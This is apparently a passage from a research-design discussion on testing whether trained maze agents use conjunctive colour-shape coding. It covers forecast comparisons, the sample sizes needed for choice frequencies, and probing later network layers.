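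The main test of conjunctive coding is to compare forecasts from the full code with forecasts from its additive part alone. For the invented agent, leaving out the pair component before computing similarities raises the red ring's forecast value from 0.41 to 0.58 and the blue cross's from 0.28 to 0.42. Both versions predict that the agent will prefer the red ring, but they differ in how often they predict it will reach neither object, so the scoring has to include that outcome. The researcher could also test whether agents with a larger pair component value the trained object more than its colour and shape would suggest.

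With 100 mazes per pair of objects, the standard error of a choice frequency near 50% is 5 percentage points, which could hide small differences between agents. Using 1,000 mazes per pair would reduce the error to about 1.6 points. This would be reasonable for the few pairs that matter most, since running a trained agent takes much less compute than training one.

The code could fail to predict differences between seeds even if removing the pair component changed every agent's behaviour. Agents might encode the objects similarly but weight the activity differently when choosing an action. The researcher could check this by adding the later layers to the forecast, for instance by measuring how much a small change in the colour or shape part alters the preferred action in single-object mazes. If that improved the forecast considerably, the agents would differ mainly in how they use the code.
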